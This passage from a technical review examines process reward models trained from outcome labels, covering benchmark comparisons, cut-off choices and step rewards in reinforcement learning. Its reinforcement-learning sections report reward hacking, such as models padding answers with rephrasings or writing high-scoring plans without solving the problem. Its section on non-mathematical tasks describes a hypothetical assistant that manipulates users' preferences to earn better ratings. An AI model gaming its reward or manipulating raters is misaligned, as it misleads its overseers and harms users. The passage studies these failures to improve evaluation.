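The base model could explain most of the gap. Two papers used Llama 3.2 3B, and their averages are within a point of each other. The 8-billion-parameter models all score 42 to 43. The exception is Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which scores about 10 points lower than models of nearly the same size. EurusPRM, a pair of publicly released 7-billion-parameter implicit PRMs, scores equally low, at 31.

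But the agreement between averages is partly luck, because the scores on the four subsets differ widely:

| Implicit PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Gao and colleagues | 39.9 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, Gao and colleagues | 51.6 | 47.8 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (DPO), Nikulkov | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 |

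For Llama 3.2 3B, a 15-point difference on GSM8K and a 10-point difference in the opposite direction on Omni-MATH nearly cancel out. The Math-Shepherd solutions are for GSM8K and MATH problems, which may explain the higher GSM8K score. Nikulkov chose the cut-off on GSM8K, and the model in the last row does best on that test.

### Scoring the prefix or the step

An evaluator can compare the cut-off with either an implicit PRM's log ratio for the current step or its running total for the whole prefix. Suppose the three steps of the pens solution get these invented scores, and the cut-off is 0:

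| Step | Human step label | Score of the current step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 (the false sum) | incorrect | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | incorrect | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The current-step score first falls below 0 at step 2, where the error is. The running total doesn't fall below 0 until step 3, because the good first step keeps it positive at step 2. But the running total is less sensitive to noise in the scores. If a sound second step had scored −0.1 by chance, the current-step rule would have wrongly flagged it as an error, and the running-total rule would not.

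The running total is closer to value, and the current-step score is closer to progress. Since ProcessBench asks where a solution first goes wrong, we might expect progress to do better, and it did when Gao and colleagues tried both rules on the same Qwen3 0.6B verifiers:

| Verifier | Whole prefix | Current step |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 23.8 | 25.4 |
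| Prefix-value model | 32.1 | 39.1 |

The choice of rule also changes the comparison between methods. Cross-entropy training looks slightly better than DPO under the whole-prefix rule but worse under the current-step rule. The prefix-value model leads the cross-entropy version by 8.3 points under one rule and 13.7 under the other, so a reader who saw only the larger lead would overestimate how much its training helped.

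### Setting the cut-off with human labels

With a lower cut-off, a verifier passes more sound solutions but also misses more errors. For implicit PRMs, a small change in the cut-off can have a large effect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses cut-offs of 0.5 for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 0.4 for Llama 3.2 3B, with β = 0.05. If the scores are sigmoids of the scaled log ratio, as in the original implicit PRM work, a cut-off of 0.5 flags text whenever the trained model assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. A cut-off of 0.4 flags text only when the trained model's probability is less than about 1/3,300 of the reference model's.

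The Qwen verifier passes 40.4% of sound GSM8K solutions and the Llama verifier passes 82.4%, although their average F1 scores are less than 2 points apart. The base models may account for some of this gap, but the cut-offs would produce a gap in the same direction.

Both Nikulkov and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* follow the convention of choosing a cut-off on one subset of ProcessBench and keeping it for the others. Choosing the cut-off uses human step labels, from 400 solutions in the GSM8K subset or 1,000 in the MATH subset. A single cut-off contains little of the information in those labels, so the verifier has still learned nearly everything from outcomes. But a developer without human step labels would have to choose the cut-off some other way, and might get a much lower score.

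The methods also use these labels for other choices. Nikulkov tried the difference between scores before and after a step, the difference between their sigmoids, and the ratio of their sigmoids, and kept whichever worked best on GSM8K for each model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also chose the temperature of its pooling rule on the MATH subset. The paper explains that held-out training data couldn't be used for this because it contains only outcome labels. That is a fair reason, but it means the method, as tested, needs some human step labels to work well.

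The subset used for tuning then counts toward the reported average. Leaving out MATH cuts the lead of *The Weakest Link Tells It All* over PQM, the next-best method on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, from about 2 points to 1. In Nikulkov's results, leaving out GSM8K puts a different method first:

| Verifier (Llama 3.1 8B) | All four subsets | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov's method | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 43.2 | 33.6 |
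| Same, scored without the reference model | 42.8 | 37.8 |

Even the original lead of 1.7 points is small for this benchmark. For a verifier with the accuracies of the Qwen model trained on PRM800K, the average F1 has a margin of error of about ±2 points from sampling alone. Testing two verifiers on the same solutions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but each was trained only once, and this margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

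### Which outcome-trained verifier is best?

In June 2025, Sun and colleagues reported a ProcessBench score of 53.0 for FreePRM. In April 2026, Nikulkov described 44.9 as the best ProcessBench result among models trained only on outcome data. FreePRM belongs in that category because its training uses no step labels, but Nikulkov's comparison doesn't include it.

The claim was therefore wrong about published scores. It is harder to say whether FreePRM is the better method, because the two differed in both starting model and training data. FreePRM started from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, and trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions. Nikulkov started from a general Llama model and used other solutions. FreePRM also leads on the three subsets that Nikulkov didn't use to tune the cut-off, where it averages 46.0 and Nikulkov's method averages 36.9.

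FreePRM's score depended more on the benchmark, however. Sun and colleagues found that F1 on ProcessBench peaked at a cut-off of 0.9 and then dropped sharply. They seem to have chosen that cut-off using the same solutions that produced the reported score. They also compared weights for the last step on all four subsets. Even with the best weight, changing the amount of training data moved the score by more than the 8-point gap between the two methods. I would treat 53.0 as FreePRM's upper limit, and would want several training runs with a cut-off fixed in advance before ranking it above the others.

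### Why best-of-N says little about steps

Best-of-N avoids the cut-off, because the verifier only has to rank finished solutions. But it tests something else. Zhang and colleagues had verifiers choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of problems. The first three verifiers in the table are the same base model trained on labels from different sources:

| Method of choosing | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
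|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, rollout labels | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| 7B PRM, labels from a language-model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority vote | 66.2 | – |
| 72B ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| 72B PRM, filtered labels | 69.3 | 78.3 |

Best-of-8 ranks the three label sources in the reverse order of ProcessBench. The reversal is fragile, because the best-of-8 scores are only a point apart, and about two-thirds of the difference between rollout and human labels comes from one of the seven problem sets. All three PRMs also did worse than a majority vote. The comparison is stronger evidence that best-of-8 barely separates these verifiers, even though one is 16 points better than another at finding errors. The contrast is even clearer for the 72-billion-parameter models, which differ by 0.4 points on best-of-8 and 39.4 on ProcessBench.

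Measured results depend on the test partly because best-of-N gives full credit for a false positive, a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose the other candidate is sound until a slip in its last line. A verifier that checks steps may reject both and then choose more or less at random, while one that only recognizes plausible answers picks the false positive and scores a point. Most PRMs miss the errors in false positives. Zhang and colleagues tested several PRMs from other teams, and none located more than 27.8% of these errors, averaged over the four ProcessBench subsets.

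Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score from each PRM. That score largely decides a solution's rank when the evaluator multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. For four PRMs (Math-Shepherd, Skywork 7B and the two EurusPRM models), the lowest score was on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The proportion was much lower for their own two PRMs. They conclude that developers who optimize for best-of-N have turned PRMs into something closer to ORMs.

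At least some of this has a simpler explanation. Value reaches 0 at the end of every failed solution, so a verifier that estimated value perfectly would give those solutions their lowest score on the last step. Verifiers trained on rollouts or final answers should show this pattern even if they weren't optimized for best-of-N. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues also found that for PRMs trained on rollout labels, ranking solutions by the last step's score worked clearly better than using the product or minimum of the step scores, while the opposite was true for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

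The rule for combining step scores can also determine which verifier wins a best-of-N comparison. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the verifiers trained on Math-Shepherd and SCAN labels come last among the methods on ProcessBench, but they beat PQM, implicit PRMs and OmegaPRM on best-of-N. Following earlier work, the researchers multiplied the step scores for the Math-Shepherd and SCAN verifiers and took the minimum for the other three. This difference in rules might explain the better best-of-N results just as well as any difference between the verifiers.

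### Verifiers that use no outcome labels

A verifier's high ProcessBench score is evidence that outcome labels taught it to judge steps only if the underlying model couldn't already do so. Prompting that model before training is a way to check, but the result can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B scores 5.1 when prompted, while the implicit PRM built on it scores 43.2. Yet the prompted model locates 44.4% of the errors in GSM8K solutions. Its F1 is very low because it accepts only 6.2% of the correct solutions, so a large part of the apparent gain may come from flagging errors less readily. A prompted 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, by contrast, scores 52.2, about the same as FreePRM.

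Gadetsky and colleagues provide a more demanding baseline. They train a PRM without step or outcome labels, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge the steps. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and compute the probability the model assigns to each sequence of signs. Suppose that for the pens solution the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus after step 1 and 0.7 to a minus after step 2. The hypothesis that step 2 is the first error then scores log(0.9 × 0.7), or log 0.63, while the hypothesis that step 1 is wrong scores only log 0.1.

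The method puts many solutions in one long text and has a model score their proposed error positions jointly, so the labels on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The researchers train a PRM by reinforcement learning to propose the positions with the highest joint score. They added a correction because this score could otherwise become very high when every solution had the same proposed position, whatever its actual errors. On ProcessBench, the trained PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same model judging each solution separately, with the largest gains on the two olympiad subsets.

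The Qwen model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the method isn't free of supervision in a wider sense. But it shows that training can bring out a model's ability to find errors without information about which solutions succeeded. An outcome-trained verifier should therefore have to beat a label-free one built on the same model and solutions.

The highest scores in these studies come mostly from models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict:

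| Verifier | Labels used to train it as a verifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, trained with TIPS | outcome | 85.2 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | none | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | none | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | none | about 79 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72B PRM | rollouts and a language-model judge | 78.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B PRM | same | 73.5 |
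| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on PRM800K | human, each step | 56.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' PRMs date from January 2025, and their 72-billion-parameter model scores highest in the table among those trained on step labels. Oddly, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 score below o1-mini, a much older model. Different prompts or a stricter standard for what counts as an error could explain this, so the top of the table probably isn't a reliable ranking of ability. ProcessBench has also been public since 2024, and its solutions and labels may have been in newer models' training data.

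### What a fair test would need

To compare training methods, researchers would have to start from the same base model, use the same solutions and repeat each training run several times. They would choose the cut-off, scoring rule and settings such as temperature on a separate set of labeled solutions. Every method would get the same number of these labels, and the researchers would report that number. Reporting how many errors a verifier finds and how many sound solutions it passes at every cut-off would make the results less dependent on the choice of cut-off. The comparison should include the prompted base model and a label-free PRM.

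The test solutions should be new and include enough cases where correctness and value differ, such as false positive solutions and sound openings that the model rarely finishes. Human graders would label the steps, and a named completer would produce many rollouts from each prefix. Researchers could then compare the verifier's scores with both the labels and the rollouts, to see whether scores that differ from the graders' labels are good estimates of value or just wrong.

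## Are induced step scores useful for training a model?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat steps that earned more than expected. The reward can come from outcome labels alone, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers add step scores in the hope that the model will learn faster if the reward also depends on which steps helped. But the model learns to do whatever raises its total reward, even if its solutions don't improve, so a score that ranks finished solutions well can still be a bad reward.

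### Rewards that add up to the outcome

Training usually credits a step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution. Suppose a model writes three solutions to the pens problem. The first is correct, with values of 0.95, 0.99 and 1 after its steps. The second contains the false sum, with values of 0.95, 0.10 and 0. The third restates the question three times, which leaves the value at 0.90, and then makes the same false sum. The solutions earn these totals under three kinds of step reward:

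| Solution | 1 per correct step | Value after each step | Progress of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2.94 | +0.10 |
| False sum | 1 | 1.05 | −0.90 |
| Three restatements, then the false sum | 4 | 3.75 | −0.90 |

If steps are rewarded for correctness or value, the padded wrong solution gets the highest total of the three, because each restatement is correct and leaves the model likely to reach the right answer. If steps are rewarded for progress, a restatement adds nothing. As before, the progress rewards sum to the outcome minus the starting value, which is 1 − 0.90 for a right answer and 0 − 0.90 for a wrong one. The starting value is the same for every solution to a problem, so the model can raise its average total only by getting the right answer more often.

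Setlur and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they rewarded a model with values. In several training runs, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that earned a positive reward without helping. In one example, it then chose the right formula for picking 4 committee members out of 25 but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

Setlur and colleagues' setup differs from the table in that it credits each step with only its own score, not the scores of later steps. Replacing progress with value then adds the same amount to every step that could follow a given prefix. This wouldn't matter if training compared all those steps at once, but in practice the model samples only a few, and the researchers attribute the failure to the extra noise.

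### What the theory guarantees

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt and not the reward of each step. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the observed totals, then trains on the fitted rewards. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated performance of any new policy is at most about

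H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) ÷ n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any combination of state and action more likely than it was in the data. Known methods that see every step's reward also need data in proportion to C, so outcome supervision is no harder statistically, up to polynomial factors in H.

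This is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel in the totals if one step's reward is too high and another's too low. The proof rules out large errors of this kind by using states that many attempts pass through. If the error before such a state varied a lot between attempts, the total error would vary too, and the fit would be bad.

In language-model reasoning, however, the state is the whole text so far, and only one sequence of steps leads to it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that covering states then means covering whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution. The comparison still holds formally, since learning from step rewards requires the same coverage, but in both cases the amount of data needed for the guarantee can be impossibly large. The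 guarantee also applies only to data collected in advance, while most reinforcement learning for reasoning collects new solutions during training.

The theorem also does not imply that outcome labels reveal which steps are correct. In the theorem, "process supervision" means seeing the true reward of each step, and that reward can be zero until the end if only the final answer counts.

In their second result, a model is rewarded for the progress of each step, measured under any fixed policy μ, good or bad. The model's expected total reward is then its own expected outcome minus that of μ. Since μ is fixed, the best model under this reward is also the best under the original one. If progress is estimated, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the estimation error and again depends on coverage.

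The result doesn't extend to values. In their counterexample, a learner first chooses between states b and c and then makes a second choice. From b the second choice earns 1 or 0, and from c it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ always makes the worse second choice, so the value of going to b is 0 and the value of going to c is 1/2. If the learner makes the better second choice, the two routes earn:

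| Route | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner rewarded for value goes through c and earns only two-thirds of the achievable reward. Rewarding progress instead gives it exactly the true rewards, because μ itself earns 0.

This guarantee covers only the end of successful training. It holds even if progress is measured under a policy that always fails, which gives every step before the last zero progress. Whether step rewards help in practice depends on how quickly the model learns from them.

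### The step credit that outcome rewards already give

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, does not score individual steps. It samples several solutions to a problem and subtracts their average reward from each solution's reward. Every step in a solution then gets the same credit, which seems to ignore the difference between good and bad steps.

Averaged over the group, it doesn't. Take again the ten solutions that share a first step, six of which succeed. The average reward is 0.6, so each success gets a credit of +0.4 and each failure −0.6. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes only the scale.) Seven solutions take the correct second step, and six of those succeed, so the average credit for that step is

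(6 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6) ÷ 7 = +0.26.

All three solutions with the arithmetic mistake fail, so the step containing it gets an average credit of −0.60. The average credits of the two steps equal their progress, and the shared first step gets an average credit of 0. GRPO therefore implicitly credits each step with its progress, measured under the model being trained. Setlur and colleagues make the general point that adding a model's own progress to the outcome reward does not change the expected update, because standard policy-gradient methods already compute that progress.

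The implicit credit is noisy, though. Most steps appear in only one solution of a group, and in the one failure among the seven solutions above, training penalizes a correct second step as heavily as a mistake. An accurate step score could reduce this noise, but it would change the direction of training only if it contained information that the model's own successes and failures don't.

### Measuring progress under another model

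Setlur and colleagues measure each step's progress under a second model, which they call the prover. They credit a step by combining this progress with the chance that the model being trained succeeds after the step. A sound step in a failed solution can then earn a reward, which encourages the model to keep exploring that approach.

In their analysis, a useful prover gives clearly different scores to the steps that the trained model proposes, without ranking them in a very different order. One candidate is the trained model itself, given several attempts. If a step leads to success with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Extra attempts make steps easier to distinguish on hard problems but harder to distinguish on easy ones. For example, four attempts widen the gap between steps with success rates of 0.02 and 0.10 from 0.08 to 0.27, but shrink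 the gap between steps with success rates of 0.50 and 0.70 from 0.20 to 0.05.

"Rewarding Progress" trained verifiers to predict progress and used them in reinforcement learning on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Test accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. That comparison doesn't seem to count the rollouts needed to train the verifier. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover (the model that completes partial solutions to measure progress) for both sizes, even though the models in training soon overtook it. A weak model can fail after a bad step that a strong one would recover from, so its progress scores can be more informative.

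The models trained this way also wrote more varied solutions. The smaller model's chance of getting at least one of N samples right was over 7 percentage points higher than after outcome-only training, for every N up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-trained model did worse on this measure than the fine-tuned model that training started from.

### Math-Shepherd's step rewards

The earlier experiments of the Math-Shepherd team used a PRM trained on hard labels from rollouts, so its scores are closer to value than to progress. They compared a reward after every step with a single reward from an ORM at the end. A simpler baseline, rejection sampling, trains a model on its own successful solutions. These are the accuracies, in percent:

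| Training | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, MATH | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| ORM reward | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PRM reward after each step | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did best in all four columns, but the ORM alone produced between three-fifths and two-thirds of each gain. The remaining differences of 0.8 to 2.4 points are small enough that repeated training runs would be useful to check them. Rewarding value apparently did not do much harm here. The team penalized the model for drifting from its starting point and limited sequences to 512 tokens, which left little room for it to pad its solutions.

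Other groups found less benefit. Setlur and colleagues reported that automatically labeled PRMs usually improve on ORMs by only 1 to 2% in reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1.

### Updating the verifier during training

A fixed verifier becomes less reliable as the model's solutions drift away from those it was trained on. PRIME, introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoids this by retraining an implicit PRM throughout. The model, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of the same language model, so every step score is initially zero. Each round then has these steps:

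1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, four by default.
2. A program checks the final answers, and a filter selects problems by the model's success rate.
3. The PRM and the reference model score every token by its log ratio.
4. The PRM trains on the new outcome labels.
5. Each token's credit combines the outcome reward with the sum of the token scores from there to the end, both relative to the other solutions.
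6. The model trains on these credits.

This needs no labels beyond those that outcome-only training already uses. Cui and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with four reinforcement learning methods. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 rounds:

| Method | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
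| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The gains are consistent but probably smaller than they look. The seven scores listed for RLOO without PRIME average 38.1, but the paper prints 36.9. Correcting this would reduce the largest gain from 4.1 points to 2.9. More than half of the gain with GRPO comes from the 2024 AIME, where the gain amounts to two problems out of 30. The 6.9% improvement that the paper's introduction emphasizes is in the reward on training problems.

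PRIME reached the same reward as RLOO alone in about half the time. Each round took 28% longer, but training needed only 40% as many rounds. In a smaller test on MATH problems, PRIME scored 18.8% and took 1.2 hours, while VinePPO, which estimates values from fresh rollouts, scored 18.4% and took 13.9 hours.

Retraining the PRM was essential. A fixed PRM first trained on 500,000 additional solutions started out more accurate, but its accuracy fell steadily as the model changed, while that of the retrained PRMs rose. A PRM started from the fine-tuned model also worked much better than one started from the specially trained version. According to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), token-level implicit rewards often generalize poorly, and constant retraining reduces how far they have to generalize.

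It is less clear that the benefit comes from judging individual steps. Cui and colleagues also tried using the PRM's running total as a value estimate, subtracting it from the outcome reward. In their simplest setup, the two uses give a token these credits:

- as a reward: outcome + score of the finished solution − running total before the token
- as a value estimate: outcome − running total before the token

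The first formula follows from the summing property, because the scores from a token to the end equal the total for the finished solution minus the total so far. The two credits differ only by the score of the finished solution, which is the same for every token. Average accuracy was 37.8% with the first credit and 36.6% with the second, compared with 36.0% for REINFORCE without the PRM. On average, subtracting a quantity that depends only on the earlier text doesn't change the direction of training. PRIME's step scores therefore act largely like a second, graded score for the whole solution, and how that score is divided among the steps mainly affects the noise.

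This also limits a claim in the paper's appendix that PRIME speeds up learning without changing which model is best. The claim is strictly true only if every finished solution to a problem gets the same final score. A PRM that scores some right answers higher than others, perhaps for their style, changes which model is best.

The PRM's own training has two other limitations. It learns from totals for whole solutions but has to score prefixes. Gao and colleagues designed their prefix-value model to remove this mismatch. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that the PRM also requires a right-or-wrong outcome, and instead uses a method that compares pairs of attempts.

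### When the model exploits the step scores

Models can exploit step scores even when people supplied the training labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward Qwen models. When they summed the step rewards in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write plans that earned high scores and then never solved the problem.

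Suppose the PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones, and the model writes two sentences of planning before the pens solution. With invented scores, the returns are:

| Step | PRM score | Return, summed | Return, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning sentence | +0.9 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Second planning sentence | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 boxes make 36 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
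| 36 + 5 = 42 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| The answer is 42 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, planning raises the total reward and attempting to solve the problem lowers it, so the model can increase its reward most by stopping after the plan. Cheng and colleagues instead assign the lowest step score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps, so adding more good steps can't make up for a mistake. In practice they use a weighted version that emphasizes the lowest scores, much like the pooling rule in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

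With this change, training on the PRM alone matched training on outcome rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Adding outcome checks for a tenth of the problems produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The model still sometimes exploited the reward, including by giving answers with only one step or none. Outcome rewards could also be exploited, and training collapsed within five updates when long, repetitive solutions passed the final-answer check.

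The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that summing step scores fails because it amplifies the PRM's errors. This explanation applies when each step is scored separately. If each step's reward is instead the change in a single value estimate, the intermediate estimates and their errors cancel in the sum, and only errors at the start and end affect the total. Such progress rewards would therefore be another way to avoid over-rewarding planning steps, although the model could still exploit a bad estimate for finished solutions.

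### A comparison with exact step checks

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in the reference solution, so it required worked solutions and didn't come from outcome labels. It shows how much a small model can gain from step rewards that are difficult to get wrong:

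| Weight on steps | Weight on outcome | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

Step rewards alone beat outcome rewards by 10 points, but adding them to outcome rewards with a weight of 0.1 made the result 4 points worse than using outcome rewards alone. The researchers suspect that the two signals conflict. Variation between training runs could also explain a drop at one setting.

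The step-rewarded model gave better final answers than the outcome-rewarded model, but its reasoning was worse. On 45 test questions, the researchers rated 22% of its solutions as logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. Its solutions also deviated further from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6, despite a penalty for excessive length. It had learned to produce calculations that appear in reference solutions, often among contradictory or repeated steps. Weighting the steps at 0.9 and the outcome at 0.1 lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, and 60% of the resulting model's solutions were valid.

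## Does the agreement hold outside mathematics?

Uesato and colleagues warned that their ORM's 85% agreement with human step labels might be specific to mathematics, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers there. Agreement may also be weaker where a verifier can easily judge the answer directly, since its score then depends less on the steps.

### How much an outcome reveals about a step

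Suppose half the steps in some task are sound and half are flawed. What an outcome reveals about a step then depends on how often each kind of step leads to a good outcome. The first two columns of percentages are invented, and the last two follow from them:

| Case | Good outcome after a flawed step | Good outcome after a sound step | Chance the step is sound, given a good outcome | Chance the step is flawed, given a bad outcome |
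|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors usually ruin the result | 5% | 80% | 94% | 83% |
| Errors seldom matter | 70% | 80% | 53% | 60% |
| The flawed step helps | 85% | 60% | 41% | 27% |

A single outcome provides 0.48 bits of information about a step if errors usually ruin the result, but only 0.01 bits if they rarely do. In the latter case, a good outcome barely changes the odds that the step was correct.

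The same gap appears with rollouts. In the first case, two rollouts are enough to classify 96% of sound steps and 90% of flawed ones correctly, if a step counts as sound when either rollout succeeds. In the second case, it takes about 120 rollouts to sort the steps with 90% accuracy. With the usual eight, almost every step in this case, sound or flawed, has at least one success, so hard labels mark nearly all of them as correct.

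More data would eventually let the verifier distinguish the steps in the second case, but it makes the third case worse, because the verifier learns, accurately, that flawed steps lead to better outcomes.

### When a bad step improves the outcome

Uesato and colleagues give manipulation as an example of the third case. If developers train an assistant to maximize the satisfaction users report, and it talks to the same users repeatedly, it might raise their reported satisfaction by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

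Suppose, with invented figures, that a manipulative reply leads to a good rating 85% of the time and an honest one 60% of the time, and that the assistant gives each equally often, so the value before the reply is 0.725. The manipulative reply has a progress of +0.125 and the honest one −0.125, so a verifier that estimated either value or progress perfectly would favor the manipulative reply.

Human step labels can avoid rewarding actions that manipulate people's preferences. If people rate each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. A step score learned from outcomes lacks this protection because it predicts the later ratings. Developers could penalize manipulation in the outcome measure, but Uesato and colleagues point out that this works only for manipulation developers can detect.

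The example is hypothetical, and their experiments didn't test it. But it illustrates how a model can influence the person who rates its replies, which it can't do with the answer key to a mathematics problem, and more training data can't remove that difference.

### Where researchers have compared scores with human labels

Researchers now use step scores for many other tasks, but they usually judge them by whether final results improve.

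| Setting | Usual outcome label | Comparison of outcome-derived step scores with human step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Code | the program passes its tests | none known |
| Multiple-choice questions | the chosen option is right | none known |
| Visual reasoning | the final answer is right | yes, for PRMs trained on rollout labels |
| Tool-using agents | the task succeeds | none known, although human step labels exist |

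### Code

Tests make it easy to label the outcome of code, but they cover only some inputs. Suppose a model writes a function to find the largest number in a list, and starts by setting the largest number so far to 0. This is wrong for a list of negative numbers. If all the tests use positive numbers, the finished function still passes, and every rollout that continues from that line can pass too. The line then gets a hard label of 1, no matter how many rollouts the developer samples.

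Several methods get step labels by running code against tests, so the labels can't be better than the tests. CodePRM, as *RM -RF* (2026) describes it, collects reasoning steps paired with code and uses the pass-or-fail results to train a model that scores each step. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) instead changes statements in a program, then compiles and runs the result. If the rest of the program stays the same, no later line can repair the error, which avoids one weakness of rollouts.

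*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) questions whether code generation needs trained PRMs. In its experiments, feedback on complete programs was more useful than feedback on single lines, and trained PRMs did worse than execution results combined with a language model's critique of its own work. These results are evidence about how to produce better programs, but it remains an open question whether a PRM trained on test results flags the same lines as an experienced programmer would.

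### Multiple-choice questions

Guessing makes multiple-choice outcomes weak evidence of sound reasoning. If a completer guesses at random among four options after a hopeless prefix, at least one of eight rollouts is right 90% of the time. With ten options, the chance is still 57%. Hard labels would therefore mark most such prefixes as correct. Soft labels would average 0.25 with four options and 0.10 with ten, which a developer could allow for.

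Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on about 2,060 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The PRMs weighted the votes of 16 solutions to each question. The table gives the accuracy of a plain majority vote, in percent, and the change in points from weighting the votes:

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | PRM trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
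| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Math-Shepherd, which learned from rollouts, helped little outside mathematics and physics. But the PRM trained on human labels did only slightly better, so a more likely cause than the rollout labels is that both PRMs trained only on mathematics. The test counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure how well either PRM judged the steps.

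To cover the other subjects, Zeng and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to look for the first bad step in each of 84,000 solutions. Its prompt included the correct answer as well as the steps, so the labels aren't based on outcomes alone. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of those in which it had found no bad step and 70% of those in which it had found one. When they removed both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on the first group fell to 7%. Including the correct answer may therefore make a model much better at judging steps, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the definitions.

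The PRM trained on these labels did better than the mathematics PRMs in every subject, again measured by final answers. The hand check covered the training labels but not the PRM's own scores.

### Visual reasoning

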